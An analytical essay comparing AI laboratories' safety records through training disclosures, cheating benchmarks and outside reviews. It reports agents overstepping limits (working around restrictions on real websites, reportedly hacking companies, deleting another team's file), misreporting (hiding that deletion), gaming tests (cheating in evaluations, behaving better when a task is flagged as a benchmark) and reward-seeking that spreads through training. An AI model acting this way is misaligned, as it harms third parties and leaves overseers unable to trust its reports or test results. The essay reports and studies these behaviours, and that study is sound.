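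Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 is the best evidence in any of these disclosures about why a model misbehaved. The company developed training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained one version with these tasks and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, perhaps partly because it had also been trained not to ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

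Anthropic, whose founders included safety researchers, therefore gave up some alignment for usability. Leike had accused OpenAI of a similar choice when he said that safety had taken a back seat to products. Anthropic's evidence at the time was weak, and it has been unusually frank about the decision, but the decision is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a laboratory's origins protect it.

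In October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Meta, Google and the companies without a confirmed case

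Meta made a similar admission about its own AI after the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Veterans of game-playing AI lead research at OpenAI and Google but not at Anthropic or Meta, so the confirmed cases come from both kinds of laboratory.

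xAI and DeepSeek are not among the confirmed cases, but a company only finds incidents like these if it looks for them. Anthropic's first search missed one because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. A company that searched less thoroughly would appear to have a better record. So would one whose models were not good enough at hacking to break in anywhere.

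Tests by outsiders avoid some of this problem. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies took unauthorized actions online during a British government evaluation. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

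### How often agents cheat

The broadest comparison comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the company measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished the task without reporting the deletion.

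| Model | Developer | Average rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Laboratories with veterans of game-playing research are at both ends of the table. The gap between Google's best and worst models, about 55 percentage points, is larger than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from something that can change between models at the same company.

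Small differences in the table mean little. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its margin of error as 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to explain this way.

Another test put OpenAI and Anthropic in the opposite order. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted how often models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. That is about 43 runs for Opus 4.7 and 54 for GPT-5.5, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These were older models doing a different kind of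 work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither is enough on its own to rank the companies confidently.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute concluded that how much a model cheats depends substantially on the details of its training, including its alignment training, and not only on its raw capability.

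Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. If they hold up, a low rate of misbehavior in a public test could partly reflect a model's ability to recognize the test.

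Release decisions affect the scores too. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for poor alignment test results before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so Gray Swan measured a model that had already passed a stricter check. DeepSeek is harder to place because InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers but does not mention any from DeepSeek.

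### What outside reviewers could see

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only an internal version of it, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

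METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had produced a detailed risk report and shown it to outsiders, so the criticism should not count against Anthropic in a comparison with companies that received no such review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI, which has founders from game-playing research, and DeepSeek, which does not, did not take part, so there is least outside evidence about those two.

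### Six laboratories are too few

Six laboratories are too few to settle the question, even with perfect information about each. If safety records were unrelated to leaders' backgrounds, the three laboratories with games veterans would still all rank above or all rank below the other three 10% of the time. This is because there are 20 ways to choose which three rank highest, and two of them produce that split. The evidence shows nothing close to such a split.

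The laboratories are not independent cases, because they all use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and researchers such as Julian Schrittwieser, John Schulman and Noam Shazeer have moved between them. The companies also differ in size, customers, computing power and the abilities of their models, any of which could affect safety more than the leaders' earlier careers.

### Studying the training itself

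A better approach is to ask which features of training make a trait more or less common. Rewards can spread a bad habit, such as looking for flaws in the scoring, in the same way as the habit of checking one's work. Suppose it appears in a share $h$ of a model's attempts, and that attempts succeed with probability $a$ with the habit and $b$ without it. After a round of training on the successes, the new share $h'$ satisfies

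$$\frac{h'}{1-h'} = \frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

If the habit starts in 1% of attempts and raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, it will appear in about 37% of attempts after ten rounds. If the developers repair the flawed tasks so that the habit no longer helps, it stays at 1%. If they add tasks that penalize looking for flaws, it becomes rarer. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows why a few badly designed tasks can matter more than a company's intentions.

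*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favors reward-seeking, in which an AI model reasons about how to earn reward instead of just doing the task. In the toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it was very rare at the start. This is plausible because thinking about what the grader wants can help on every kind of task, unlike a trick that works on only one. The result is still only a hypothesis about real systems. If it is right, the pressure toward reward-seeking is growing at every laboratory that extends reinforcement learning to new subjects, regardless of who leads it.

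Anthropic has run a small experiment of this kind on a real model. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment tasks. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The midway model averaged 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy averaged 2.8. This is only one comparison in simulated situations, but it is much better evidence about causes than a comparison between Anthropic and xAI, because both models came from the same company and shared the same earlier training.

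Outsiders would need extensive access to do this kind of work. METR has proposed that independent investigators look into whether misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That question was off limits at OpenAI. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate the Claude incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
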